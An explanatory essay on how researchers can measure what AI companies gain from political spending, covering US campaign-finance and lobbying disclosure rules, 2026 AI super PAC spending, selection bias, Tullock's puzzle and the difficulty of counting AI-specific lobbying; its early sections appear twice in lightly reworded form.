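# Measuring What AI Companies Gain from Political Spending and Lobbying

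## What is being measured, and why it is hard

AI companies spend money on politics, as banks, oil companies and drug makers have for decades. They hire lobbyists and former government employees, and their founders and investors help fund election campaigns. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Those that campaign on AI policy spent $79 million on 68 seats in the US Congress in the 2026 cycle, according to a public tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Economists and political scientists have tried since the 1970s to measure what companies gain from such spending. Most of their evidence on campaign gifts and lobbying comes from the US, because its disclosure law produces data that many countries lack, and most of it concerns older industries.

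When an AI company spends money in Washington and gets a rule it wanted some months later, it is hard to tell whether the money caused the rule. To find out, researchers need a full list of the ways the company could have spent money and an estimate of what would have happened if it had spent nothing.

### Where the money can go

Federal law forbids a company to give its own money to a candidate for federal office, but the Federal Election Commission (FEC) explains that a company may pay the running costs of a political action committee (PAC). The PAC collects voluntary contributions, mainly from employees and shareholders, and passes them on to candidates. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists limits per candidate per election of $5,000 for an established PAC and $3,500 for an individual. Primaries and general elections count separately, so an executive could give one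 candidate $7,000 over the cycle. The executive could also give $44,300 a year to a national party committee. Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), a law firm's notice to clients, gives November 3, 2026 as the end of the cycle.

That party gift may now be worth more to a candidate, because on June 30, 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The limits on direct gifts to candidates survived. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) points out that the ruling also left in place the limits on corporate PACs and companies' freedom to fund outside groups.

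The large sums go to super PACs. A super PAC may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, but it may spend without limit for or against them, and companies and individuals may give it as much as they like. Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not contribute, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The contractor ban covers a company that sells AI models to a federal agency, from the day the agency asks for proposals until the work is done. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors*, the company's employees may still give their own money, and the ban does not apply to state and local elections. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also lets a contractor keep paying for its PAC.

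A researcher has to decide whether a political gift made in an individual's name counts as the company's spending or the person's. Many of the big AI gifts of 2026 were made this way. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favors light regulation and one national rulebook overriding state laws. Stan also lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife among the network's biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its donors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who gave $1 million.

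Companies may give directly to inaugural funds, which pay for a new president's ceremonies, and there is no cap on donations. According to the FEC's *Inaugural committee reports*, the fund must name every donor of $200 or more by the 90th day after the ceremony.

Lobbying, meaning paid contact with lawmakers or officials to influence a decision, has no cap either. The law requires only quarterly disclosure. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, lists the thresholds. A company with its own lobbyists must register once its lobbying costs more than $16,000 in a quarter, and an outside firm must register a client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over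 three months. Contacts with most career civil servants do not count. A trade association that lobbies must name a member company only if the company contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and also helps plan or direct it, so a company that only pays dues need not be named.

Non-profit "social welfare" groups, or 501(c)(4)s, may spend money on elections as long as politics remains secondary, and they do not have to disclose their donors publicly. In *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) show that this limit does little to restrict political spending. Suppose a company gives $1 million to one such group, which spends half on politics and grants the other half to a second group, which does the same. Total political spending is $500,000 after the first group, $750,000 after the second and $875,000 after a third, and it approaches $1 million as the chain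 grows. Donors can also set stricter limits than the law does. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections, according to Sledge.

The last channel is hiring former officials. A former congressional chief of staff must wait one year before lobbying the member she worked for, but a company may hire her immediately to advise on strategy. Her salary need not appear in any lobbying report if she spends less than 20 percent of her time on lobbying. Tom Daschle, a former Senate leader, joined a lobbying firm in 2005 as a policy adviser and did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

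### Three ways a correlation misleads

Even with a count of spending and a list of favourable decisions, researchers cannot observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the company or the rule without the spending. They have to estimate it from other companies or other years. The simplest method, comparing companies that spent with companies that did not, usually gives a wrong estimate.

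Selection is the most common reason. Companies that spend differ from those that do not, or they back politicians who already agree with them. In a hypothetical example, four AI companies compete for federal contracts, and political spending has no effect on who wins.

| Company | Government sales team | Political spending | Contracts won | Contracts it would have won without spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
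| Alder | Yes | $2 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Birch | Yes | $2 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cedar | No | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Dogwood | No | $0 | $6 million | $6 million |

The two spenders won $40 million in contracts on average, and the other two won $8 million. An analyst without the last column would see $32 million gained from $2 million of spending, or $16 for every dollar. The true figure is zero, and Alder and Birch each wasted $2 million. Their government sales teams won them the contracts and also gave them a reason to hire lobbyists. Isolating the effect of spending would require comparing spenders with non-spenders that also have a sales team, but the table has no such non-spenders. The real data are likely to have similar gaps, because a handful of large companies dominate AI development.

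The effect of election spending is also hard to measure. After the primaries, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed would have won anyway, so the network's win rate is almost useless as evidence of what it achieved. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

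Causation can also run backwards. Companies tend to start lobbying when they learn that an agency is about to act, so the expected decision causes the spending. Some contributions are made after a vote, as thanks. Legislators in powerful positions may also ask for money and hint at hostile regulation if they don't get it, in which case a company pays to avoid that regulation. The bias can go in either direction. For example, a company facing a severe rule may lobby hardest and still lose, and a naive comparison would then make lobbying look harmful.

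When one company's spending also benefits others, comparing companies that spend with those that don't underestimates the effect. Suppose Alder alone spends $2 million and causes Congress to pass a preemption law, which overrides state AI rules and saves each of the four companies $20 million. Comparing Alder with the other three would show an effect of zero, even though its spending produced $80 million for the industry. Because Birch gets its $20 million without spending anything, it has a reason to let Alder pay.

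### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in US politics. Campaign spending that year was about $200 million. At an ordinary rate of return, that would have paid back perhaps $250–300 million, yet government decisions worth hundreds of billions were supposedly for sale.

*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updated the numbers. Defence companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. That is roughly one dollar given for every $10,000 of contracts. The ratio may be even larger for sugar. Thomas Stratmann had earlier estimated that, without the industry's contributions, the House would have voted down the sugar programme in 1985 by 210 to 203. It survived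 by 267 to 146. If that estimate is right, $192,000 in contributions bought more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 per dollar.

Returns that large should not last, because existing donors should give more and new ones should start giving until another dollar earns no more than it would elsewhere. Neither had happened. Only 60 percent of the 500 largest US companies had a PAC, and only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit, so the law was not holding them back. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that political giving did not earn huge returns on most public policy.

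They also looked at direct evidence, surveying nearly 40 articles on PAC money and votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They then ran their own analysis of how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. With the usual controls, an extra $60,000 of corporate PAC money was associated with a rise of up to 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with more than 30 points for replacing a Democrat with a Republican. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, which controls for the member's settled views and district, the effect of the $60,000 fell to about a tenth of a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent influence came from PACs giving more to members who were already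 inclined to vote with business.

This also casts doubt on the sugar figure, since sugar producers had good reason to give to members who already favoured the programme. But roll-call votes can also understate influence, because they record only the final vote and not favours done in committee or inside an agency.

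## What is being measured, and why it is hard

AI companies spend money on politics, much as banks, oil companies and drug makers have done for decades. They hire lobbyists and former government staff, and their founders and investors pay for election campaigns. Super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaign on AI policy spent $79 million on 68 seats in the US Congress in the 2026 cycle, according to a public tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Economists and political scientists have tried since the 1970s to work out what companies gain from such spending. Most of their evidence on campaign gifts and lobbying is American, because US disclosure law produces data that many countries lack, and most of it concerns older industries.

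Suppose an AI company spends money in Washington and some months later gets a rule it wanted. To tell whether the money caused the rule, a researcher needs a full list of the ways the company could have spent money and an estimate of what would have happened if it had spent nothing.

### Where the money can go

Federal law forbids a company to give its own money to a candidate for federal office. The company may, however, pay the running costs of a PAC (political action committee), according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The PAC collects voluntary contributions, mainly from employees and shareholders, and gives them to candidates. *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (FEC, 2025) lists a limit of $5,000 per candidate per election for an established PAC and $3,500 for an individual. Primaries and general elections count separately, so an executive could give one candidate $7,000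 over the cycle, which ended on November 3, 2026, according to *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), a notice from the law firm Covington. The executive could also give $44,300 a year to a national party committee.

That party gift may now be worth more to a candidate, because on June 30, 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court reasoned that the remaining limits on gifts to candidates, together with the rules on earmarked gifts and disclosure, already stop donors from using a party to get around the candidate limits. The limits on corporate PACs and companies' freedom to fund outside groups did not change, according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial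 Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

The large sums go to super PACs. A super PAC may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, but it may spend as much as it likes for or against them, and companies and individuals may fund it without limit. Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not contribute, under the rules in the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The contractor ban covers a company that sells AI models to a federal agency, from the day the agency asks for proposals until the work is done. Its employees may still give their own money, according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors*. The ban does not apply to state and local elections, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lets a contractor company keep paying for its PAC.

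Many of the big AI political gifts of 2026 were made in the names of individuals. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan also lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife among the network's biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave it $1 million. A researcher has to decide whether to count gifts like these as the company's spending or the person's.

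Companies may give unlimited amounts directly to inaugural funds, which pay for a new president's ceremonies. Within 90 days after the ceremony, the fund must name everyone who gave $200 or more, according to the FEC's *Inaugural committee reports*.

Lobbying, meaning paid contact with lawmakers or officials to influence a decision, has no cap either. The law requires only quarterly disclosure, with thresholds set out in the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). A company with its own lobbyists must register once its lobbying costs more than $16,000 in a quarter, and an outside firm must register a client that pays it more than $3,500. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one contact for a client and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Contacts with most career civil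 servants do not count. A trade association that lobbies has to name a member company as a backer only if the company contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and also helps to plan or direct it, so a company that only pays dues need not be named.

Non-profit "social welfare" groups, or 501(c)(4)s, may spend on elections as long as politics is not their primary activity, and they don't have to name their donors publicly. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) shows how a chain of grants can get around most of this spending limit. Suppose a company gives $1 million to one such group, which spends half on politics and grants the other half to a second group, which does the same. Total political spending is $500,000 after the first group, $750,000 after the second, and $875,000 after a third, and it approaches the full $1 million as the chain grows. Donors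 can also set stricter limits than the law does. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections, according to Sledge.

The last channel is hiring former officials. A former congressional chief of staff must wait one year before lobbying the member she worked for, but she can advise on strategy in the meantime, and her salary does not have to appear in any lobbying report if she spends less than 20 percent of her time on lobbying. Tom Daschle, a former senator, joined a lobbying firm as a policy adviser in 2005 and did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

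### Three ways a correlation misleads

A count of spending and a list of favourable decisions don't show what would have happened to the company or the rule without the spending. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it from other companies or other years. The simplest method, comparing companies that spent with companies that did not, usually gives the wrong answer.

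Selection is a common reason the gains from political spending are hard to measure. Companies that spend differ from those that do not, or they back politicians who already agree with them. Suppose four hypothetical AI companies compete for federal contracts, and political spending has no effect on who wins.

| Company | Government sales team | Political spending | Contracts won | Contracts it would have won without spending |
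|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | $2 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Birch | Yes | $2 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cedar | No | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Dogwood | No | $0 | $6 million | $6 million |

Alder and Birch each spent $2 million on lobbying and gained nothing from it. Their sales teams won them the contracts and also gave them a reason to hire lobbyists. Because the two spenders won $40 million on average and the other two companies won $8 million, an analyst who lacks the last column would credit lobbying with the extra $32 million, or $16 for every dollar spent. The obvious remedy is to compare only companies that have sales teams, but every such company in this table also spent money on lobbying, so there is no non-spender to compare them with. Similar gaps are likely in the real data, since a handful of large companies dominate AI development.

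The effect of election spending is also hard to measure. After the primaries, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Most of those candidates would have won anyway, so the network's win rate is almost useless as evidence of what it achieved. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

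Political decisions can also cause the spending. A company may start lobbying because it learns, or hears a rumour, that an agency is about to act. Some contributions arrive after a vote, as thanks. Powerful legislators may also ask for money and hint at hostile regulation if a company refuses, and the company may then pay to avoid it. The resulting bias can make lobbying look more or less effective than it is. For example, a company facing a severe rule may lobby hardest and still lose, and a naive comparison would then make lobbying look harmful.

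Shared benefits push the estimate down. Suppose Alder alone spends $2 million and causes Congress to pass a preemption law, which overrides state rules on AI and saves each of the four companies $20 million. Comparing Alder with the three companies that spent nothing gives an estimated effect of zero, although the spending saved the industry $80 million. Because Birch benefits without spending, it has a reason to keep its money and let Alder pay.

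### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in US politics. Campaign spending at the time was about $200 million, which at an ordinary rate of return would have paid back perhaps $250–300 million. Yet the government decisions supposedly for sale were worth hundreds of billions.

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updated the numbers. Defence companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement, so they gave roughly one dollar for every $10,000 of contracts. An earlier study by the economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that, without the sugar industry's contributions, the House would have voted 210 to 203 against sugar producers in 1985. With them, the subsidy survived by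 267 to 146. If that estimate is right, $192,000 in contributions bought more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 per dollar.

Returns like that should not last, because existing donors should give more and new ones should start giving until another dollar earns no more than it would elsewhere. Neither had happened. Only 60 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had a PAC, and only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit, so legal limits were not holding donors back. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that if a market for policy existed, it did not decide most policy.

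"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" surveys nearly 40 articles on PAC money and votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. The paper also analyzes how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. With the usual controls, an extra $60,000 of corporate PAC money went with a rise of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved the score by more than 30. When the analysis compared each member only with himself or herself in other years, which removes the effect of the member's settled views, the $60,000 went with a rise of about a tenth of a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

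Selection, then, accounts for most of what had looked like influence on votes. It also casts doubt on the sugar figure, since sugar producers had good reason to give to members who already favoured the subsidy. But a roll call records only the final vote, so the test misses favours done in committee or inside an agency.

### Why the sums stay small

Ansolabehere and colleagues favored the explanation that political giving is a form of consumption. People give to politics as they give to charity, because they care and can afford it. About $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections came from individuals, who gave $115 on average and could hardly have expected a private return. In races for state governor from 1976 to 2000, campaign spending rose roughly in step with personal income. State government spending had no separate effect, though it should have if donors were investing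 in the hope of a share of it.

Later work on executives has weakened this argument somewhat. Bombardini and Trebbi report a 2025 study by Edoardo Teso, who found that company directors and executives supply 19 percent of all federal campaign donations, and that their gifts to a member of Congress rise by 11 percent when the member joins a committee that matters to their company. Someone who gives purely for pleasure has no reason to react to committee assignments. But 11 percent is a modest increase, so much of the giving could still come from conviction. It is hard to tell from this evidence why AI donors give. A founder who funds a campaign for tighter rules on his own industry may believe in the rules or may expect them to burden rivals more, and the filing is the same in both cases. The 2003 argument also relied on small donors' money to dilute everyone else's, but Andreessen and Horowitz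 together gave as much as 430,000 average donors did in 2000, without adjusting for inflation.

A second explanation is that money buys access, which is cheap. One estimate from the 1980s put an hour of a legislator's time at about $10,000. Interest groups spent roughly ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions in 1997–1998, which fits the idea that contributions secure access and lobbyists then use it to influence policy. Bombardini and Trebbi, in earlier research with Marianne Bertrand, found that when a politician moves to an unrelated committee, lobbyists with ties to that politician typically switch to the new committee's subject and drop their old one. Clients seem to be paying in large part for those ties. If so, the gain will be in the wording and timing of decisions, which vote counts don't measure.

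Threats may explain more than either, and they are the hardest to measure. A legislator who believes that a super PAC will fund a challenger may give way before it spends anything, so the most effective threats never appear in spending records. Bombardini and Trebbi acknowledge that their totals miss this effect, and they offer a theory of it but no estimate. AI super PACs copied their approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that built a large reserve, punished opponents and rewarded allies in both parties. In a 2026 New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and he lost. But the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, and Public First had spent about $15 million on the other side, so it is unclear what lesson other legislators drew. To find an effect, researchers would need to study how legislators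 who were not attacked behaved.

The remaining explanation is that political spending only looks small because so much of it goes unrecorded. Bombardini and Trebbi added up five components for 716 large US companies in 2015–2016: campaign gifts, lobbying, the politically motivated share of charitable grants (which they estimated at 14.3 percent), ties to federal agencies, and the votes of employees. The total averaged $7 million per company, about 0.05 percent of revenue, and campaign gifts were the smallest part. They left out money passed through 501(c)(4) groups because they could not trace it.

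However, their total is a poor denominator for calculating a return. Its largest component is the value of employees' votes, which they put at $145.60 per domestic worker, but no company paid that money. They also value hires from federal agencies by the extra contracts those hires bring in, which counts part of the gain as spending. Their total is better evidence of how much influence large companies hold than of how much they pay for it.

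These difficulties determine the order of work. The first step is to measure spending in every channel, because an analyst who finds only a tenth of it will report a gain per dollar ten times too large. The second is to define the gain, since a contract, a higher share price and a deleted clause in a bill come in different units and go to different people. The third is to find a comparison that shows what would have happened if the company had spent nothing, such as a donor who backed the loser of a very close election. Testing for regulatory capture, in which an industry steers rules away from the public interest and towards its own, is worthwhile only after these steps. A company can cause a rule that also serves the public, so evidence of influence alone does not establish capture.

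## Counting what AI companies spend on politics

A spending record has one row for each payment, with the date, the payer, the recipient, the amount and the filing it came from. For an American AI company, most rows come from quarterly lobbying reports, campaign finance reports and the donor list of the president's inaugural committee. State registers and the European Union's Transparency Register add a few more. Some payments appear in two of these sources and others in none, so adding up every figure gives the wrong total.

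### Lobbying reports

Lobbyists report to Congress on Form LD-2 within 20 days of the end of each quarter, and anyone can download the filings in bulk. An outside lobbying firm files one LD-2 per client and reports its income from that client. A company with its own lobbyists files one for itself and reports its lobbying expenses. Both round the amount to the nearest $10,000, and a filer with less than $5,000 only ticks a box. The filer picks broad subjects from a fixed list that includes taxes, trade and defence. For each subject, the filer describes the specific issues in free text, lists the houses of Congress and agencies contacted, and names the lobbyists. AI is not on the list, so anyone who lobbies on it has to mention it in the free text under another subject.

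Lobbying filers don't name the officials they spoke to or split the money they report between issues. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that the law on agents of foreign governments already requires those names, so the same rule would be feasible for ordinary lobbyists.

The lobbying expenses a company reports must include what it paid to outside firms. If a company reports $2 million in expenses and its four outside firms together report $500,000 in income from it, the company spent $2 million, and adding the two figures counts the $500,000 twice. The same company may also file under several names. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gave $2.9 million for Google, while *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) gave $4.13 million for its parent, Alphabet, which files through subsidiaries such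 as Google and YouTube. A researcher should list a company's filing names before adding up its spending.

Lobbying disclosures do not show what companies spend on advice that stops short of lobbying. For example, the AI defence company TurbineOne works with a large lobbying firm, Forbes Tate Partners, on its AI messaging. The firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so it does not disclose the fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

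### Election and inaugural reports

PACs, super PACs and parties report to the FEC. They list the name, address, employer and occupation of each donor who gives more than $200, with the date and amount. They also list the recipient and purpose of each payment they make, and the candidate each advert supports or opposes. The employer field is messy free text. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018), in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, had to correct misspelt, miscoded and partial entries by hand.

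The employer field lets a researcher link staff gifts to a company, but it doesn't show whether the company steered them. Bombardini and Trebbi cite a 2022 study by Jan Stuckatz, who found that 16.7 percent of employees' donations went to candidates whom the employer's PAC also supported. The share was 21.1 percent for executives and 12.9 percent for other staff. Some of that overlap would exist without any influence from the company, because people often join companies whose politics they share. The safest course is to keep individual gifts in their own column and calculate every result with and without them.

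The $200 threshold hardly matters for AI money, most of which arrives in very large sums. The timing of disclosure matters much more. A super PAC must report a large purchase of adverts within a day or two, but it names its donors only in its next regular report. The last regular report before the November 3, 2026 election covered the period through October 14, so a super PAC that raised its money later did not have to name its donors until December 3. Cook (2026), in *Pop-Up Super PACs with Undisclosed Donors Spent Millions Days Before Midterms*, reported that several new groups had spent millions of dollars in the last days of the campaign without having to name a donor. Any count of 2026 election money made before December is therefore incomplete.

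Published totals for AI election money also differ because they count different things. The tracker that Stan cited put spending by AI super PACs on congressional races at $79 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. Quartz (2026) reported that the industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs. Donors may not deliver everything they promise, and a super PAC may keep some of its money in reserve, as Leading the Future's network did when it still reported $34 million in cash in late October. A record should list both money raised and money spent, since a large reserve can frighten a legislator without being used.

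The total also depends on which recipients the count includes. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government. A count limited to the AI industry's own super PACs leaves that gift out.

The inaugural committee's report lists each donor's name and address with the date and amount of the gift, but not what the committee spent the money on. Companies that lobby must also list their inaugural gifts in the LD-203, a report they file twice a year, so a researcher can check one report against the other.

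### Payments through new Delaware companies

Leading the Future works through two affiliated super PACs, Think Big on the Democratic side and American Mission on the Republican side. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that both had hidden whom they were paying. Its *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reports that Think Big had paid over $6.4 million, 96.8 percent of its spending, to a new company called Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid over $4.1 million, 94.4 percent of its spending, to another new company, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By late October the payments had grown to $21.3 million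 for Lantern and $17.4 million for Summit Ridge, according to Sledge's figures as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

These payments don't affect a count by donor or by race, because the super PACs still had to list who gave them money and which candidate each advert was about. But they hide who made the adverts, bought the airtime or ran the polls, so researchers can't separate airtime from consultants' fees. Nor can they check whether a vendor also worked for the candidate, which is one sign of illegal coordination. Campaign Legal Center argues that the law requires super PACs to name these subcontractors. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. In late October the FEC lacked the quorum it needed to rule on the complaint.

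A company set up on the donor's side distorts the record more. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Straw Donor Scheme Funneled Over $2.5 Million to PACs* (2024) describes an obscure Delaware corporation, Ardleigh Impact, that began making six-figure gifts to super PACs about three months after it was formed. If the allegation is right, the donor listed in the FEC's data was only passing on someone else's money. A researcher looking for AI money should therefore check when each corporate donor was formed and whether it has any other business.

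### States and Brussels

Federal totals leave out lobbying in the states, where much AI legislation starts. In Illinois in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI backed rival bills on the liability of AI developers, and Munis notes that the federal figures include none of that effort. Each state has its own thresholds, forms and deadlines. California's quarterly reports, for example, list the bills a company lobbied on, while the free text of a federal LD-2 report often omits them. To get a national total, researchers have to combine federal and state records by hand.

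The EU's Transparency Register covers lobbying of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Registration is formally voluntary, but senior Commission officials generally meet only registered lobbyists. Companies update their entries once a year and give their costs as a range, so researchers can't use the register to detect quarterly changes or small increases. Each entry also lists the EU laws the company tried to influence, the number of staff involved and the associations it belongs to. The Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, including dates and subjects, so researchers can see who met whom, which they can't learn from American filings.

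### The latest quarterly figures

The newest federal lobbying reports, filed in October, cover July to September 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review by the news division of POGO, a government watchdog.

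The table compares these figures with earlier ones from Quartz and two Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The earlier combined totals in the last row are calculated from POGO's growth rates.

| Federal lobbying, $ million | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
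| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.36 | under 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 3.6 | 3.57 | under 5.9 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.69 | under 5.9 |
| Anthropic | in last row | 1.97 | in last row |
| OpenAI | in last row | 1.20 | in last row |
| Nvidia | in last row | under 1.97 | in last row |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia combined | about 4.7 | about 6.1 | about 7.5 |

Meta, Amazon and Google still spend more than the AI labs, but their spending barely changed between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's rose by about 35 percent over the same period. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent roughly twice as much in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Quartz. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in the second quarter, so part of the increase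 may be a response to that threat.

Published counts of Nvidia's second-quarter lobbying spending disagree widely. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that Anthropic had outspent Nvidia, which puts Nvidia below $1.97 million. POGO's combined total implies about $2.9 million. Quartz gave $21.25 million for Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together, and subtracting the other four companies' known figures leaves $4.6 million for Nvidia. These can't all be right. The counts may include different subsidiaries, or some may add outside firms' fees to a company total that already includes them. The best source for the number is Nvidia's own LD-2.

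### Two counts of AI lobbying

These company totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, including taxes, privacy and child safety. Two organisations have tried to measure AI lobbying separately. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists, or 26 percent, had worked on AI that year.

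Bloomberg Government searched lobbying reports for a list of keywords and added up the income on every report that matched. It left out the reports that companies file for themselves, which is a big omission. Meta alone spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), but the count includes only what Meta paid to outside firms. The count also includes the whole fee from each matching report, even when the report also covers tax or trade. The omission makes the total too low and the extra fees make it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

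Tanglis and O'Grady counted every lobbyist with at least one report that year mentioning AI, autonomous vehicles, data centres or a few related terms. A lobbyist who raised AI once in January counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. The headline figure counts a lobbyist with five clients only once, so they also counted pairs of lobbyists and clients. The number of pairs rose 265 percent from 2022 to 2025, reaching 6,110, while the number of lobbyists rose 168 percent.

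Federal lobbying totaled more than $4 billion in 2023, according to Bombardini and Trebbi. Bloomberg Government's figure is about 3 percent of that, while applying Public Citizen's 26 percent to the same total would give about $1 billion. The true figure for AI is probably between the two, but neither method can narrow the range.

Keyword matching adds its own errors. A search has to match whole words, or "AI" will turn up in "Medicaid". Bloomberg Government's list includes "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses", which catch some work that has little to do with AI policy. In *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier searched for filings on federal preemption of state AI laws and found that nearly all of the earlier matches were about banks and other financial institutions. Keyword matching also misses relevant work. Tanglis and O'Grady note that a filer who wrote "energy infrastructure" may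 well have been lobbying on data centres.

The growth rates are uncertain too. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some lobbyists may have started to write "artificial intelligence" for work they had previously called software or privacy. A keyword count would record that change of wording as new lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady say the surge in lobbyists has throttled federal AI regulation, but a count of lobbyists can't establish that.

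### One filing, many answers

A single lobbying report shows why it is so hard to tell how much of a company's lobbying spending goes to AI. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Microsoft paid the lobbying firm West Front Strategies $60,000. According to cainhillier, one section of the report lists emerging technologies, AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, online platforms' liability for what users post, privacy, and government surveillance. A second section covers antitrust, and a third names two patent bills. The report gives only one sum for all ten topics.

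| Rule for dividing the fee | Share | AI lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| AI came up only in passing | almost none | just above $0 |
| Split equally by section, then by topic | 1/21 | $2,900 |
| Split equally by topic | 1/10 | $6,000 |
| Count the whole section that mentions AI | 1/3 | $20,000 |
| Count AI, emerging technologies, cloud and supply chains | 4/10 | $24,000 |
| Count the whole report | all | $60,000 |

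Any of these rules is defensible, and the results differ by a factor of more than 20 even without the first row. The lower bound is just above zero because the report lists AI. The upper bound is the whole fee, since lobbying on antitrust or patents could also concern AI. Because the fee is rounded, that bound could be almost $65,000. The $10,000 uncertainty from rounding is larger than the AI share under an equal split by topic.

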